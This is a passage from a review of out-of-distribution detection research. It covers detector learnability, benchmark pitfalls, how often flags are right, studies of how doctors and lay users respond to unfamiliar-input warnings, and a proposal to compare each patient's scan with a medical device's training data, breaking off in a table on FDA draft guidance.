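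Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. Fang and colleagues had required a number of training examples that suffices for every permitted case. Garov and Chaudhuri also allow the number to depend on the case, so a detector may keep collecting examples until it has enough. Their main results are:

| Assumption | Learnable with enough examples? | Can one number of examples suffice for all cases? |
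|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | No, with two or more features | No |
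| The same, and the familiar inputs are not concentrated on single points or lines | Yes | No |

The first row disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work. Without further assumptions, unfamiliar inputs could lie between familiar examples, however many the detector has.

This problem can be solved if unfamiliar inputs are known to always be more than a certain distance, such as 0.1, from familiar ones. A detector can then accept every input within 0.1 of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

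The gap has to exist in the numbers the detector uses. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but they overlapped in the features of the airplane, cat and truck classifier, and further training on those three categories might never separate them. A developer also can't measure the gap in advance without examples of the unfamiliar images the detector will meet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice partly because real data, or at least the standard test sets, have convenient properties such as this gap.

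### What benchmark scores measure

*MOOD* (2026) studied detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. It reports that image detectors commonly reach an AUROC above 0.85, especially when the unfamiliar images are very different. On the materials data, the best detector that had learned only from familiar examples averaged 0.531. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of test images affects results more than the choice of detector. Some benchmarks were trivially easy, and others included images that were practically impossible to detect.

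Some bad results also come from mistakes in the tests. Balachandran (2026) examined a detector for scanned documents in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the training data also included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. This kind of error does not explain Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets and found signs of the error in only one, which was probably a hard pair instead. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had labelled examples of both groups still did better than every detector without them.

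Good results can be misleading too. Many developers adjust a detector using some images from an unfamiliar set and then test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this with a stricter test in which the whole set was new to the detector. The table shows average AUROCs for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six trained on CIFAR-100:

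| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Fitted combination of 13 scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The linear classifier had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of images. On CIFAR-100, it did worse on a new set than the detector that had used no unfamiliar images. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation set, a common practice, did not inflate the results.

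Li and colleagues' oracle is also a linear classifier tested on the same sets it learned from. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang's version beat the unfitted detector by about 0.10 in the usual test but by only 0.03 on new sets. Much of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle may therefore be out of reach for any detector that has to work on new sets. These detectors are unreliable rather than useless, since an AUROC of 0.89 on new sets is still far better than guessing.

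### Unfamiliar origin and likely error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object to the goal of detecting unfamiliar images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, they argue that a safety monitor should reject inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a network's accuracy on small photographs fell from 94% to 80% when they doubled the brightness, and to 38% when they quadrupled it. It is unclear at what brightness the images stop belonging to the training distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

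They also calculated how well a detector that always recognised unfamiliar images would catch a network's errors. The 54 tests covered two networks and combined three familiar image collections with new categories, altered images and images designed to fool the network. For the new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. In the other two groups, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Such a detector will miss a larger share of errors when unfamiliar images are rarer.

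Later work supports this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, adopts the distinction and repeats that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did less well at predicting errors. Klingspohn and colleagues found much the same for molecules.

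Whether detecting an unfamiliar image also means detecting an error depends on what is unfamiliar about it. A classifier always mislabels an image from outside its categories, but it may still correctly label a known category in new conditions. A standard survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), offers a second definition that covers both cases, in which detectors should flag inputs to which the model can't, or shouldn't, extend what it has learned.

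Error detection, like recalibration, depends on data with known answers, which don't exist for wholly new conditions. This is a reason to keep a separate measure of unfamiliarity. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a system with two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error. Unlike Prom, it accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their own thresholds. Two scores worked clearly better than one when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginally better when they were similar. These gains are a best case because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test images, which guarantees that two scores do at least as well as one.

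### How many flags are right

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn against treating "unfamiliar" as "unsafe". A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, so a detector that reacts to the ceiling would raise needless alarms. Familiar inputs can also be unsafe. A car built for Europe may misread a Chinese road sign, a European sign that was rare in its training data, or a common sign that it failed to learn. A measure of distance from the training data is unlikely to catch the last of these errors.

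They advise engineers to set measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For a dangerous machine, catching nearly all unfamiliar inputs matters more than a high AUROC, but too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it.

Even a precise target doesn't say how often a flag will be right, because this also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

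| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about a quarter:

share of flags that are right = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065 = 25%

A flag still raises the chance that an input is unfamiliar from 2% to 25%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.4%. But a developer who tested the same detector on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images would find that 94% of its flags were right. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

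Reducing false alarms helps most. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector still catches 80% of them, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make 62% of flags correct. In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs, and 80% is already optimistic for difficult images. In Li and colleagues' tests of the confidence score, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate caught only 33.5% of unfamiliar images on average. With those rates, and 2% of inputs unfamiliar, only 12% of flags would be correct.

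The same table can be used to estimate how often flagged and unflagged outputs are wrong. Suppose the model gets 4% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones wrong, whether or not they are flagged. About 132 of the 650 flagged outputs would then be wrong (20%), compared with about 400 of the 9,350 unflagged ones (4%). A flagged output is nearly five times as likely to be wrong, so it is worth checking, but three quarters of all the errors are in unflagged outputs.

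## Warnings about unfamiliar inputs shown to doctors and lay users

A warning about an unfamiliar input is useful only if it helps the person who sees it make a better decision. People can over-rely on an AI by accepting an incorrect output, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct one. A good warning should reduce over-reliance without adding much under-reliance, which is difficult when most flagged outputs are correct. Researchers have asked doctors and lay users about such warnings and recorded their reactions, but have rarely tested whether the warnings improve decisions.

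### Doctors' reactions to an input alert

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) interviewed four radiologists and four other physicians, all of whom regularly read chest X-rays. After two practice cases, each doctor looked for pneumonia in 24 X-rays using slides that imitated a diagnostic program. Every slide gave a prediction and a confidence from 50% (completely unsure) to 100%. Slides that predicted pneumonia also had a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

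Eight of the slides carried an alert for very high confidence, very low confidence, a heat map focused outside the lungs, or an input unlike the training data. For the input alert, the researchers chose X-rays that looked like those of children, which a model trained on adults may misread. This alert was a short phrase and a red box around the unusual information. The alerts for low confidence and odd heat maps were also red, while the one for high confidence was green. When the program was wrong about a child-like X-ray, the doctors also saw a detailed version of the alert, with a longer phrase and examples of typical training X-rays with and without pneumonia.

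All four non-radiologist physicians wanted the input alert in future systems, and three thought it had improved how they used the program. Only one radiologist agreed on either point. Radensky and colleagues suggest that the non-radiologists depend more on the program and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. The three doctors who knew most about AI were the most positive about the alert.

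Four of the eight doctors mentioned disregarding the program because of the alert. But each doctor saw the alert on only two X-rays, and the program was right about one of them. The interviews covered opinions and habits, so they cannot show whether ignoring the program made the doctors more accurate.

One doctor called the alert a nuisance because the AI seemed to be making excuses for itself. Another had to read it several times to understand it. A third objected, "The confidence really says everything that I need to know." But confidence often doesn't fall on unfamiliar inputs, so it isn't always enough. The slides gave the doctors little chance to notice this. The researchers were short of child-like X-rays that the model had misread, so they took one it had read correctly with 73% confidence and presented it as an error with 60% confidence, which is low enough to give a doctor reason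 to doubt the program even without the alert.

A doctor who liked the alert took it to mean that the program's confidence was lower than usual. That reading is reasonable unless the confidence score has already been adjusted for atypical data.

The detailed version was unpopular. None of the doctors found the typical training images useful, although three thought such details might help junior doctors or help with rarer diseases.

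In a follow-up experiment with 33 radiologists, the researchers tested only the alerts for high and low confidence, because radiologists had liked these most and the others seemed to need much more design work. Each radiologist read nine X-rays with a version of the program that gave alerts and nine with a version that didn't. For each X-ray, they rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, saw the program's output and rated it again. The alerts made no significant difference to how far the radiologists moved towards the correct answer, whether the program was right or wrong.

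The X-rays may have been too easy. Before seeing the program's output, the radiologists were already right about seven of the eight with extreme confidence, on average. They could also see without an alert that 51% is low and 99% is high. An input alert adds information that the confidence score doesn't contain, so this experiment didn't test its effect on accuracy.

An earlier experiment by Suresh and others, which Radensky and colleagues cite, gave participants information about a model's training data. On abnormal images, these participants were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve. Rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't improve accuracy if the person then gives another wrong answer, or rejects correct recommendations just as often.

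### A familiarity score called "confidence"

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) studied lay people, who might photograph a mole in poor light or point a skin-cancer app at the wrong thing. Participants saw simulated results from three classifiers, one for skin cancer in photographs, one for abnormal lung sounds in recordings and one for Parkinson's disease in motion-sensor readings.

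The researchers converted the output of an out-of-distribution detector into a number from 0 to 100. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs would pass and scaled the numbers so that inputs within the threshold scored 90 to 100 and all others scored below 90. Users saw this number on screen as a "Confidence Score", with an explanation that 100 meant the system had very probably seen similar data during development and 0 meant it very probably had not.

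The 192 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had an average age of 43. Each judged 24 scenarios, half with the score and half with only the input and the result. The scenarios covered all three kinds of data, familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and positive and negative results. Participants read that each model was 90% accurate. They rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it, such as seeing a doctor.

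High scores increased trust (effect size 0.48) and low scores reduced it (0.32), on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. The scores had less effect on decisions (0.18 overall), and that effect was larger for positive results (0.26) than for negative ones (0.10).

Participants also learned something about which inputs suited the system. After each kind of data, they looked at five new examples and picked those they expected to get a high score. The researchers divided the number of examples that appeared in both the participant's selection and the correct one by the number that appeared in at least one of them, so a perfect match would be 1. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data. People seem to learn more from the score when they can understand the input themselves.

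So lay users respond to an input score in the direction the designers intended. It is less clear whether they make better decisions, because the scenarios were hypothetical and the study compared willingness to act rather than outcomes. Someone who gets the result "malignant" with a low score might become less willing to see a doctor. That does no harm if the photograph shows a face, but staying at home could be dangerous if it shows an unusual mole, or a mole on darker skin than the training data contained. An app could avoid this by telling the user to take another photograph or to have a doctor look at the mole anyway.

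The name "confidence score" is also misleading. The score measures how closely a photograph resembles the training photographs, but an example screen shows a confidence score of 99.7 beside the result "Malignant", which many people would read as a 99.7% chance of cancer. A mole that looked halfway between benign and malignant could get the same score if the training data contained many like it, even though the classifier could do little better than guess whether it was malignant.

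The researchers' own tests show how misleading this could be. Their lung-sound model correctly classified 78.5% of familiar recordings, and they designed the score so that 95% of such recordings get 90 or more. Even if every correctly classified recording scored that high, only 83% (78.5 ÷ 95) of the familiar recordings with scores of 90 or more would be classified correctly.

The classifier was right on only 2% of recordings from a different stethoscope. The best of the three detectors flagged 46% of these recordings at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The other 54% would have had scores of 90 or more beside results that were nearly all wrong.

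The name also makes the effect on trust harder to interpret. If participants took a high score to mean that the result was probably correct, some of the extra trust was over-reliance. A label such as "similarity to training data" would avoid this confusion and allow a true confidence score to be shown beside it. Park and colleagues did not compare labels and left the best way of presenting the score to future work.

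### People and AI on unfamiliar cases

Ignoring a system's output on unfamiliar inputs is sensible only if the person would do better alone. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared people and AI on such inputs in three tasks. In two, participants read a short profile of a criminal defendant, including age, race and prior offences. In one of these, they predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of release before trial, and in the other, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read an online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had.

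The researchers trained the first model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the second only on defendants aged 26 or over, and the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, divided equally among six conditions, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The conditions differed in whether participants saw the AI's predictions and what explanations they got, but none warned them that a case was unfamiliar.

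The table gives the accuracy of participants who had no help and of the AI on the same cases:

| Task | Familiar, people | Familiar, AI | Unfamiliar, people | Unfamiliar, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did worse on unfamiliar cases in every task, but people working alone seldom did better than the AI on those cases. If a flag had persuaded people who would otherwise have followed the AI to ignore it on every unfamiliar case, their accuracy on those cases would have risen by 0.9 points in the first task but fallen by 1.6 in the second and 8.2 in the third. A flag tells users that the AI may be less accurate than usual, but they also need to know whether there is a better alternative.

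The table also shows that cases unfamiliar to a model can be easier or harder for people. Participants were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, but less accurate on younger defendants than on older ones.

On familiar cases, people with AI assistance were less accurate than the AI alone in every task and condition. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, and in the two tasks about defendants people with assistance were occasionally slightly more accurate than the AI, but never by a statistically significant amount. These results fall short of the ideal, in which people accept the AI's correct predictions, reject its mistakes, and so do better than either would alone.

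Participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on younger defendants than on older ones. Agreement also fell among participants who had never seen the AI's predictions, so at least part of the drop must have come from people and the model reaching different answers independently. Participants might also have sensed that the AI was weaker on younger defendants, even without a flag. For the biographies, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, although the AI was less accurate there.

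Liu and colleagues suggest that future systems could show users how similar a case is to the training data. They also cite Chiang and Yin's study of how people rely on a model when they know the data have changed.

Judges might have done better than Mechanical Turk workers on the cases about defendants. The same doubt applies to much of this research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, criticises the field's dependence on lay users and crowd workers. About a third of the studies it examined used simulated AI.

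### What displayed confidence does to decisions

Unfamiliar inputs are most dangerous when the system is both wrong and confident. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer.

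The AI answered half of the 20 puzzles correctly. Its confidence label was a good guide on eight puzzles, where it was high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven, where it was high for a wrong answer or low for a correct one. On the other five, confidence was medium.

With helpful labels, the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. With misleading labels, it raised accuracy by only 2 points.

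The researchers measured over-reliance using puzzles where the participant started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The ratio of participants switching to the wrong answer to keeping the right one was 0.14 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high. They measured under-reliance as the ratio of rejections to acceptances when a participant had a wrong answer and the AI gave correct advice. This ratio was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low, so participants usually accepted correct advice with a high-confidence label but usually rejected it with a low-confidence label.

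False alarms put warnings on correct outputs, so if people treat an input flag like a label of low confidence, they will reject much good advice. The size of the effect is uncertain because each puzzle always had the same label, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The participants also had reason to be wary of an AI that was wrong half the time.

Low confidence scores make clinicians cautious too. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. A program that was 81% accurate helped them. When its confidence score was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it gave no score. When the score was 90% or more, they were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate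 than without a score.

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this drop to over-reliance. However, neither trust nor agreement rose significantly when the score was high, so this explanation is doubtful. The clinicians also used the versions of the program in a set order, and later versions marked the suspected tumour as well as giving a score. The effect of the score is therefore hard to separate from the effects of practice and the markings.

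Showing a model's uncertainty does not prevent over-reliance on the model. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each one. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications. Explaining the uncertainty reduced the experts' confidence in wrong classifications with high uncertainty, but results were mixed for those with low uncertainty. A flag on unfamiliar inputs could be most useful for these low-uncertainty errors, because the uncertainty score gives no warning of them.

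People may also learn from a system's scores over time, and accurate scores may not always be the best ones to learn from. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people made judgements before and after seeing an AI's predictions. One group saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, and another saw the same AI's probabilities after recalibration. As the title indicates, the poorly calibrated version improved people's own calibration. Improving calibration is a different goal from helping people decide the case in front of them, and in the logic puzzles misleading confidence made those decisions much worse.

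### Handing unfamiliar cases back to people

Some systems use low confidence to pass difficult cases to a person. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters why the system is unsure. They asked 130 people to check a program that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures and could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". A green border meant confidence of 80% or more, and a yellow border meant lower confidence. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture mislabelled at the end of a round.

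The program made five mistakes per round, and all of them had yellow borders. For one group, the mistakes were on cats and dogs, and for the other, they were on squirrels and other small mammals, which the participants knew the program could not classify.

| Measure | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of five | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Average time to correct a mistake | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
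| How well people felt they understood the program, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

People whose program failed on unfamiliar animals felt they understood it better and worked faster, but they corrected fewer mistakes. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the program performed or how willing they were to rely on it. Harris and colleagues suggest that participants may have become complacent because the program marked every unfamiliar animal, but also note that the difference was small and may have been due to chance.

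Since a yellow border always meant a mistake, participants could have found every error by checking only the yellow pictures. Some did so and left the green pictures to the program. Others checked every picture because they did not trust a program that made so many mistakes. One said that checking them all defeated the purpose of having the program.

In practice, flags miss many errors and often mark correct outputs. People who check only flagged outputs will overlook the unflagged errors, but checking everything saves no time. Harris and colleagues' experiment can't show how people would balance these risks, because its yellow borders marked every mistaken label and no correct ones.

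The yellow border also didn't distinguish between an ambiguous picture and an unfamiliar one. Participants could tell these apart themselves, because a squirrel is plainly neither a cat nor a dog. The child-like X-rays in Radensky and colleagues' interviews were also easy for a radiologist to recognise, which may be another reason most of the radiologists didn't want the alert. An input flag is more useful when the reader can't see the difference, as may be the case when images come from a different scanner. None of these experiments tested such a case.

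### Withholding the output

A system can also withhold its output when the input is unfamiliar, which Park and colleagues recommend as one use of their detector. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) makes the related argument that AI should advise clinicians only when its confidence is high enough, because clinicians have to check every suggestion and a confident but wrong one may bias them. The paper uses a threshold of 6 on the model's own confidence scale of 1 to 10. Confident outputs on unfamiliar images would pass this test, so withholding them would require a separate threshold for unfamiliarity.

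Doctors disagree about whether they want a suggestion when the program is less reliable. Radensky and colleagues asked six of their participants, and two said no, while the other four wanted one in at least some situations. The researchers also cite an argument for always showing suggestions, whatever the program's confidence, because people need to see them to learn when the system works.

Whether to flag an output or withhold it depends on how useful the output still is. Park and colleagues' skin classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Such a diagnosis is useless, so the app should request another photograph. In Liu and colleagues' profession task, however, the AI was right about 77% of the unfamiliar biographies, and unaided people were right about 68%. Withholding the AI's predictions would have deprived people of useful advice. A designer could set two thresholds,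 flagging the output for moderately unusual inputs and withholding it only for extremely unusual ones.

### Colour, wording and reasons

A colour can suggest a decision that the designer didn't intend. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared traffic-light colours with decimal numbers. They asked 104 people to choose replies to ten customer emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email. For two of the emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second.

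In one of these cases, people saw either a score of 0.50 or a yellow light for the first reply, and either a score of 0.24 or a red light for the second. Of the people who saw numbers, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw colours. The researchers think the red light may have misled people about the correct reply. In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43 and both lights were yellow. Of the people who saw colours, 88% chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers. The two yellow lights suggested that both replies deserved consideration, while one reply still had a higher score.

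The emails came in a fixed order and may have differed in difficulty, so these two cases are weak evidence for either display. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task. Even so, the red light suggests a risk for input flags. Users may take a red box around an unfamiliar X-ray to mean that the diagnosis is wrong, when it means only that the system's confidence may be unreliable. Red also had three meanings in Radensky and colleagues' slides, so the doctors had to read the text to learn which problem the program had. A neutral colour for unfamiliar inputs might avoid both problems, but these studies did not test one.

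The wording can also mislead. One doctor in those interviews thought the alert about unusual heat maps might mean that the program had reached some brilliant conclusion in an exceptional case. Radensky and colleagues concluded that this alert should make clear that the program is less reliable. The same advice seems sensible for input alerts, since "unusual" or "anomalous" could refer to the patient, the image or the diagnosis. With a phrase such as "The system has seen few X-rays like this one, so its confidence may be wrong", the reader would know what is unusual and why it matters.

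A useful alert might also say how the input differs from the training data. According to *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians need to know about the data behind a model's confidence, including how severe the patients' conditions were and which other illnesses the data left out. The doctors who saw typical training images did not find them useful, but one of them readily understood that the training data included few children. A warning such as "This looks like a child's X-ray, but the system was trained on X-rays of adults" may therefore work better than comparison images.

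Giving such a reason requires more than a distance score. In the interviews, the researchers chose the child-like X-rays by hand and knew why they were unusual. A detector that compares long lists of features can find that an image is far from the training data without identifying a cause a doctor would recognise. A wrong reason could be worse than none if it leads the reader to dismiss a correct warning. Of the six doctors who discussed this, three wanted the program to specify the problem in at least some cases, but one preferred it not to.

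Warnings could also advise users on what to do next, but this has not been tested either. Radensky and colleagues propose adding a recommendation to retrain the model on similar data, which would help a developer more than a doctor with a patient waiting. A doctor might benefit more from advice to read the X-ray without the program or ask a colleague. Two of the doctors said they would seek another opinion or more information about the patient when they disagreed with a high-confidence prediction, so an input alert could recommend steps that some doctors already take.

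### Alert fatigue

People who see many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. Radensky and colleagues mention this as a possible complication in healthcare but did not measure it. They acknowledge that their eight alerts in 24 X-rays were probably far more frequent than alerts would be in practice. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, a third of the pictures had yellow borders. In the studies by Park and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, half of the cases were unfamiliar.

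Flags in ordinary use would be rarer but more often wrong. With the detector in the earlier example, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would see six or seven flags, only one or two of them on unfamiliar images. After a few weeks, the radiologist might reasonably conclude that flags seldom matter. Most doctors would also never learn whether a particular flag was right, because the program would give no feedback and the patient's true diagnosis might take months to emerge.

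Warnings are difficult to test when unfamiliar inputs are as rare as they are in practice. If 2% of the X-rays in the study of 33 radiologists had been unfamiliar, the 594 readings would have included about 12 readings of unfamiliar X-rays, six with alerts and six without, which is far too few to measure an effect on accuracy. Researchers therefore make unfamiliar cases more common, but this gives participants more reason to take each warning seriously than they would have at work.

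Of these experiments, only Radensky and colleagues' interviews showed people an input flag beside a separate confidence score, and they did not test whether the flag made decisions more accurate. *Warnings and Endorsements* is also about improving collaboration between people and AI when some inputs are outliers. To isolate the effect of a flag, a trial would have to show the same cases and confidence scores with and without it. The trial would also have to measure accuracy separately on flagged and unflagged outputs, because people may assume that an unflagged output is safe. To study alert fatigue, it would have to run for weeks in ordinary work, whereas the interviews with the eight doctors lasted about 50 minutes each.

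## A proposal to compare each patient's scan with a device's training data

The doctors in Radensky and colleagues' interviews saw the input alert beside the program's diagnosis. Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA) would warn doctors earlier, before the AI processes the scan. The idea comes from *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), written for Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank that favours market-based health policy. "Generalization" here means that a device works on real patients and not just on the data its makers used. DSA has not been built yet, and hospitals could choose whether to use it.

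### How the comparison would work

A hospital would upload the patient's scan to DSA software run by the device's manufacturer or an outside vendor. The software would compare the scan with the images that the manufacturer used to train and test the device, and combine four measurements into one score. In this invented example, each measurement runs from 0 to 1:

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
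| Similarity to the training images as a whole | 0.90 |
| Share of training images that are highly similar | 0.50 |
| Similarity to the testing images as a whole | 0.30 |
| Highest similarity to any one testing image | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the score is 0.53. Paragon Health Institute would give the testing images more weight, because the manufacturer used them to check that the device works. If they count double, the score falls to 0.47. With a threshold of 0.50, the scan would pass under equal weighting but be an outlier under double weighting.

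Two of the measurements could mislead. One is the share of training images that are highly similar to the patient's scan. If 100 of 1,000 training images are highly similar, the share is 10%. If the manufacturer adds 9,000 images of other kinds of patients, the share drops to 1%, although the device still has the same 100 relevant examples. A count of similar images, like Schumacher and colleagues' local data density, would avoid this problem. The fourth measurement doesn't account for whether the device read the most similar testing image correctly. If the device misread that image, the similarity is a reason for concern.

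The doctor would see an alert that the scan differs significantly from the device's data. The paper doesn't specify the wording or whether the alert would give a score or a reason. It stresses that the alert is only a sign that the training or testing images represented such scans poorly, not a prediction that the device will fail.

### The three responses

A doctor who receives a warning could avoid the device, require further validation of its output, or give the output less weight. How practical these choices are depends on the device. Some AI devices only alert radiologists to scans that may be urgent. The federal rules for these devices, reproduced by the medical software firm Innolitics, describe them as working in parallel with standard care. A radiologist therefore reads every scan anyway, and a patient whose doctor avoids the device loses at most an earlier reading.

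Avoiding the device is a bigger loss when it does something a doctor can't. One of the paper's examples is Sybil, which predicts the risk of lung cancer up to six years ahead from a single CT scan. A radiologist can look for a tumour that is already there but has no comparable way to predict future risk, and no second test can confirm the prediction today. A doctor could give the prediction less weight, but the paper offers no rule for how much less.

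The warning comes before the device gives its answer, so a doctor who decides not to use the device can't be influenced by a wrong answer. But the doctor has to make that decision without knowing the device's answer or its confidence. Uploading the scan also takes time, which matters most for urgent scans.

### The argument for checking each patient

Developers and regulators often judge training data by whether it includes enough patients of each age, sex and race. Paragon Health Institute argues that these categories are too broad. A dataset can include every group even if its images all look much alike, so a patient from a well-represented group may have a scan unlike any of them. A device may also work well for a patient from a poorly represented group.

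Scans also differ for reasons unrelated to the patient. Two machines can produce different contrast and resolution for the same body part. In a heart ultrasound, the operator's choice of angle affects the measured thickness of the heart wall. DSA would compare the finished images, so it could detect such differences.

The proposal builds on Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu's argument for "selective deployment", which means using an AI tool only for groups on which it works well. In one of their examples, doctors would not use a breast cancer algorithm for men because it was trained only on women. DSA would apply the same idea to individual patients rather than groups.

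The paper also compares DSA with three existing ideas. Independent certification of a device would require experts to label a large collection of patient images from many machines, and the certificate would describe the device only at a single date. An outside assessment of the training data would cost less but would not account for the individual patient. Doctors could read a description of the data themselves, but according to the paper they probably would not do so consistently, since they often neglect drug labels.

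With DSA, the manufacturer would not have to publish its training data, which competitors could exploit and critics could use to shame the company. According to the paper, standard software sold to many hospitals should also cost less than consultants, which would help rural hospitals. The paper gives no cost estimate, and someone would have to update the comparison images whenever the manufacturer retrained a device.

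### The evidence so far

The paper's figures mostly concern how little testing many devices get. It cites Windecker's study of 903 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found reports of clinical performance studies for about half. For a quarter, the manufacturers stated there had been no such study. The paper also cites Lee and colleagues, who linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls and found more recalls per device among those without clinical validation. These figures are a good reason to worry about untested devices, but they don't show that the devices failed on unusual scans or that a similarity score would have identified those scans.

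The claim that DSA would work rests on image-comparison methods that engineers have tested on tasks such as recognising faces and finding duplicate images. Finding scans that a diagnostic model will misread is a different task. Paragon Health Institute calls DSA a hypothesis and accepts that only experiments can establish the thresholds.

Microsoft has published a walkthrough of a similar comparison, with abdominal CT scans as the reference set. The method had to pick out images that differed from that set, including mammograms, MRI scans and chest CTs. Such a check could catch a scan sent to the wrong device, but an abdominal CT with unusual anatomy would be much harder to recognise as atypical.

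### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guide to what manufacturers should submit and tell users. Its recommendations are not binding, although some of the regulations it cites are. It approaches the problem differently from DSA:

| Subject | FDA draft | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The labelling describes all known limitations, and an optional "model card" lists known cases where inputs won't match the development data | A warning about one patient's scan |
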